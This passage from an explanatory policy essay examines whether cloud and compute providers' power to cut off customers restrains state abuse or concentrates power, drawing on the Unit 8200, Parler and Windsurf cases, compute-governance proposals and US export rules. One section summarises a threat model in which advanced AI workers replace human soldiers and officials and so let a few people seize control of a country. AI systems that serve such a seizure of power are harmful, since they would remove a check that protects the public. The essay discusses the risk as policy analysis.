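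Berger suggests that American lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a say when a company wants to cut off a foreign security agency. If they extended that rule to AI developers, a compute owner might need Washington's approval before carrying out a threat to cut one off. A developer that Washington valued would then have much less to fear from the compute owner, while one that had quarrelled with the Pentagon might have more to fear.

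## Would providers' power to cut off users restrain abuse or concentrate power?

If compute owners gain real leverage over AI companies and governments, they might use it to stop abuses that courts and legislatures let pass. They might also use it to make decisions that belong to the public. Both views have serious defenders, and past cases offer some support for each.

### Companies as a check on the state

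The hopeful argument comes from debates about police and intelligence work. Governments that want to read people's messages depend on the few companies that carry and store them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls these companies "surveillance intermediaries" in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). They have financial and ideological reasons to protect their users, and he describes three ways in which they resist governments:

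- They refuse to cooperate voluntarily, insist on proper procedure and go to court.
- They redesign their products to make surveillance harder.
- They try to win over legislators and the public.

In 2016, for example, Apple challenged a court order to help the FBI unlock one of the San Bernardino attackers' iPhones. Rozenshtein thinks such resistance can strengthen democratic control, because it draws judges and legislators into decisions that agencies would otherwise make alone.

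Berger applies the idea to Microsoft and Unit 8200. Apple could only refuse to open a phone, but Microsoft could take away the machines that ran the surveillance. Berger thinks this matters because the other checks are weak. Courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security. Unit 8200's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023 also gave it a strong reason to collect more data, and Berger doubts that the security establishment would restrain itself. No court or regulator appears to have limited the store of phone calls in the three years before the Guardian reported it, while Microsoft restricted the unit within two months of the report.

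But Microsoft didn't stop the surveillance, and companies cooperate with governments much more often than they resist. In one six-month period, Google received 16,823 requests from law enforcement agencies and supplied at least some information in about 80% of cases, according to *Technology Developments in the Law* (2018), in the Harvard Law Review. Many of those requests were no doubt proper, but a check that companies apply so selectively is weak. Providers have also helped censors, though not always on purpose. When Amazon stopped Signal from disguising its traffic, it removed a way to get around blocking in four Middle Eastern countries.

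Apple also took its dispute to a judge, while Microsoft decided on its own how to treat its customer. Rozenshtein warns that companies undermine democratic control when they make technical changes on their own that prevent governments from using lawful powers. No court has ruled on whether the Unit 8200 store was lawful. If it was, Microsoft's decision comes close to what Rozenshtein describes, and if it wasn't, Microsoft did what a court should have done.

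Berger has his own doubts about companies acting as judges. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to mass surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, should also worry about what governments do with Word and Windows. He wants companies to publish clear policies in advance, and warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. So far, though, the Israeli military has mostly moved from one American company to two others.

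### Providers as inspectors

A law could specify which abuses providers should look for, so that they wouldn't have to decide for themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for the most advanced AI. It compares compute providers to banks, which must identify their customers and act against money laundering. Providers would protect AI models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers tell regulators, and restrict the ones that break the rules.

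If a law required developers to notify the government before a very large training run, a cloud provider could ask for proof of notification before giving a customer access to the chips. It could then check that the customer's use matches what was declared, and slow or stop the work if it doesn't. Because few companies can supply enough chips, the regulator would have only a handful of providers to supervise.

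Some of those inspectors would have a stake in the result. Google trains its own models, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recognise that a provider and a developer with close ties might collude on false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. A provider can also have a reason to hinder a developer. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, so it might gain from an inspection that delayed Anthropic's next model.

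The proposal is better suited to restraining companies than governments. A rule that binds every provider would stop a developer from moving its work to another one, as Unit 8200 did. But a government is unlikely to write such a rule against its own intelligence service, the kind of customer Berger worries about.

### The customer checks that Washington proposed

The United States came close to requiring some of these checks. On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained very large AI models. The department could have blocked certain customers or set conditions on their use of cloud services, as Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* explains.

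Supporters were worried about Chinese and Russian hackers, who were renting American machines to hide behind American internet addresses on networks that the National Security Agency may not monitor, The Record reported. Cloud companies replied that the checks would cost a great deal and that skilled hackers would get past them with fake identities. The i2Coalition, an association of mostly small and mid-sized internet companies, objected to the rule's breadth (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). The think tank ITIF saw no clear evidence that the rule would work and added that foreigners might trust American clouds less if Washington seemed to be interfering with cloud customers (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

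The department apparently never adopted the rule. The last event in Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* is the end of the consultation on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted. Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI (Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In* (2025)), one of the two orders the proposal was based on.

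Customer checks came back in November 2026 through export controls. BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from avoiding American chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

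The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a leading AI developer uses. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that they must also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

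In 2024 the department asked for comments first, and the proposal stalled. This time it put the rule into force immediately and will take comments until 19 January. The new rule also depends more on who owns a customer than on what the customer does. A Chinese-owned company that uses the chips to forecast the weather counts towards the limit, and it can't get off the list by behaving well. The rule may therefore cause more cut-offs, but it gives providers no leverage over what their customers do.

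### What a provider can see without reading anything

Providers have to notice abuse before they can act on it, whether they act for a regulator or for themselves. Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud companies and found that most already collect a lot of useful information for billing and maintenance.

| What the provider records | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
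| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the chips are training a model or serving users | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity of the chips in each machine | The same, more precisely | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
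| Code and data | What the model is and what it is for | Providers normally can't inspect this |

A rental bill is enough to estimate the scale of a customer's work. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 30 days (2.592 million seconds). Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and in practice they reach 40% of that. The total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

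This is just above 10^26, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report a training run. But the developer might have trained ten smaller models, or none. Power use and network traffic help distinguish these possibilities. In a large training run, thousands of chips work steadily and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. Chips that serve users constantly send and receive outside traffic.

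Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one test on research data, it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are illegal training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of both the legal and the illegal jobs. It will catch 9 or 10 of the illegal runs and wrongly flag about 50 legal jobs, so about five in six flagged jobs will be legal. The provider would have to investigate each flagged job before it cut anybody off.

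The larger problem is finding out a customer's purpose. Of the records in the table, only the data itself would have shown that Unit 8200 was storing phone calls. Software that transcribes intercepted conversations uses chips in much the same way as software that transcribes calls to a bank. A provider can tell them apart only by reading the files, questioning the customer or hearing from an informant. Microsoft, which looked only at its own business records, relied on the Guardian's sources.

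### Why better enforcement means more surveillance

A provider that wants to catch more abuse has to collect more information about its customers. Under the 2024 proposal, it would have recorded each foreign customer's owners, payment details, where the customer used the cloud from, and the IP address and time of each visit, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud*. A customer can split a training run among several providers to stay below a threshold, as money launderers split payments. Rival providers would have to share information about their customers to detect this.

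Once a provider has such records, governments can demand them. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. The two hopeful proposals therefore conflict, because the companies Rozenshtein describes protect people partly by making their data harder for governments to get, while those Heim and colleagues propose would keep records for regulators to use. A dissident group that rents machines from Amazon may reasonably want its data shielded from governments and fear a provider that keeps such records.

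To limit the damage, Heim and colleagues would apply their checks only to the few customers with enough chips to build the most advanced models, and would let providers report a customer only when they had good grounds to suspect a violation. They also hope for "confidential computing", in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that the provider can't look into. The customer could then prove that it had run a required safety test without revealing its model. In 2024 this technology still needed work before anyone could rely on it.

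Restricting the checks to very large customers answers much of the privacy objection, because these customers are few and mostly companies, but it misses abuses that need little compute. The November 2026 rule, by contrast, may require an operator to establish who owns even its small customers, because its threshold seems to apply to all the restricted companies in a data centre together.

### A few executives

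Critics who say that providers act selectively can cite real decisions. Amazon removed Parler but kept Palantir, and said the government should decide whom it could sell to. Anthropic cut off Windsurf when a competitor was about to buy it. Musk reserved the right to take back Anthropic's machines if its AI harmed humanity, a standard that only he can interpret. None of them had to hear the other side or follow precedent.

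Political pressure makes providers' power to cut off users more dangerous. The US Constitution severely limits the government's power to silence a publisher, but not Amazon's. An official who couldn't lawfully order a site offline may get the same result by calling the site's provider. Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks may have been such a case, though the company denied acting because of government pressure.

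*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that very advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize control of a country. Coups have always needed willing soldiers and officials. If AI systems could replace those people, their refusal to take part would no longer prevent a coup.

Compute matters to this argument because it determines how many AI workers someone can command. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest AI company will have about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI could match people using as much computation as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million (10^23 ÷ 10^17) and 10 billion (10^23 ÷ 10^13) digital workers.

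Control of compute could become concentrated in several ways. Rising costs could leave only one or two leading AI projects. A government could pool its country's compute in a single government project. A company that was ahead could stay ahead by buying up chips. Within a project, senior people could direct more compute to their own work.

This account of concentration relies on cost trends, forecasts and invented scenarios, and cites no case of a provider cutting off a customer. It is mostly about people who run AI projects, not those who rent machines to them. But a cut-off would fit the argument well, because a compute owner that builds its own AI could weaken a rival and strengthen itself by taking back the rival's chips for its own use. SpaceX will be free to start doing this to Anthropic in January, though it would lose its biggest customer.

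Davidson and colleagues also cite evidence against their own view. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, which helps smaller developers catch up. More than 20 groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. They think the pressures towards concentration are stronger, but that is a forecast. Past cut-offs provide little evidence about it, though Amazon's did not keep Parler offline permanently.

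An independent compute owner might also prevent a seizure of power. If the head of an AI project turned it against the government, the owner could switch off the machines. A project head who owned the machines would be much harder to stop.

Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's systems can take over. This is sensible, but it makes companies less able to restrain governments. Unit 8200 could leave Microsoft because other large clouds were available. A provider can stop a determined government only if the government can't replace it or the provider's rivals also refuse. A biased or mistaken executive would also do the most harm under those conditions.

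### What the usual remedies would have changed

Under a rule requiring 30 days' notice, counted from 9 January 2021, Parler could have stayed on Amazon's servers until 8 February. If it had still relaunched on 15 February, it would have been offline for a week instead of 35 days. But it would also have been online during the inauguration, when Amazon feared more violence. Such a rule would therefore need an exception for emergencies, which Amazon would surely have used.

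An appeal soon after the suspension might then have helped Parler more than the notice. Parler was already offering concessions, and an appeal body could have made Amazon specify which ones would be enough. Parler might have got its servers back in return for better moderation. Heim and colleagues include an appeal process in their scheme. Appeals would probably help little-known customers most, such as those whose accounts an automated system closes by mistake. They would have made little difference in the case of Unit 8200, which had seven weeks' warning and used it to leave.

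**A duty to serve.** Electricity companies generally can't refuse a household because they dislike its politics. If cloud providers had the same duty, Amazon would have needed a legal ground to drop Parler, and so would the six large hosts that turned Parler away. But Microsoft would have had to keep storing the Palestinian calls until a court found the storage unlawful. In effect, every customer would get the protection from being cut off that Israel negotiated in the Nimbus contract.

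Scarce chips make the duty harder to apply. Anthropic said it was short of capacity when it cut off Windsurf, and a regulator enforcing the duty would have had to decide which customers to serve first. The duty would not have helped Nayara or Amsterdam Trade Bank either, because sanctions would override it. Those customers needed clearer sanctions rules, such as the shared ones Christakis proposes.

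Parler got a quick court ruling, but the judge applied a contract that allowed Amazon to do almost anything. An independent reviewer would have needed a different standard, perhaps whether a complete shutdown was proportionate to the danger. An outsider with the power to impose penalties can achieve a lot, as the Amsterdam judge did by making Microsoft open the bank's records.

In the Unit 8200 case, a European data protection authority could perhaps have ordered Microsoft to preserve the files and then examined them, which Microsoft itself wouldn't do. The authority would have had to act within days, before the unit moved the files. An Israeli reviewer would have had the same reluctance to overrule the security services that Berger sees in the courts.

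Public ownership of compute could protect users from some cutoffs. If the International Criminal Court had kept its email in a Dutch public data centre, on software it could run without Microsoft, American sanctions would have had much less effect on its prosecutor's account. A public owner can also have duties that a private one doesn't. An American government cloud would have had to respect Parler's right to free speech, although that right doesn't protect incitement to violence.

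With enough government-owned machines, Unit 8200 could have stored the calls without giving any company's engineers, employees or shareholders a chance to object. Davidson and colleagues advise against putting a country's AI development into one central project unless other dangers make it necessary. Public compute protects a customer best when the government that owns it isn't the one the customer fears. The court might be safer using a Dutch state data centre than Microsoft, but a group investigating the Dutch state might prefer Microsoft.
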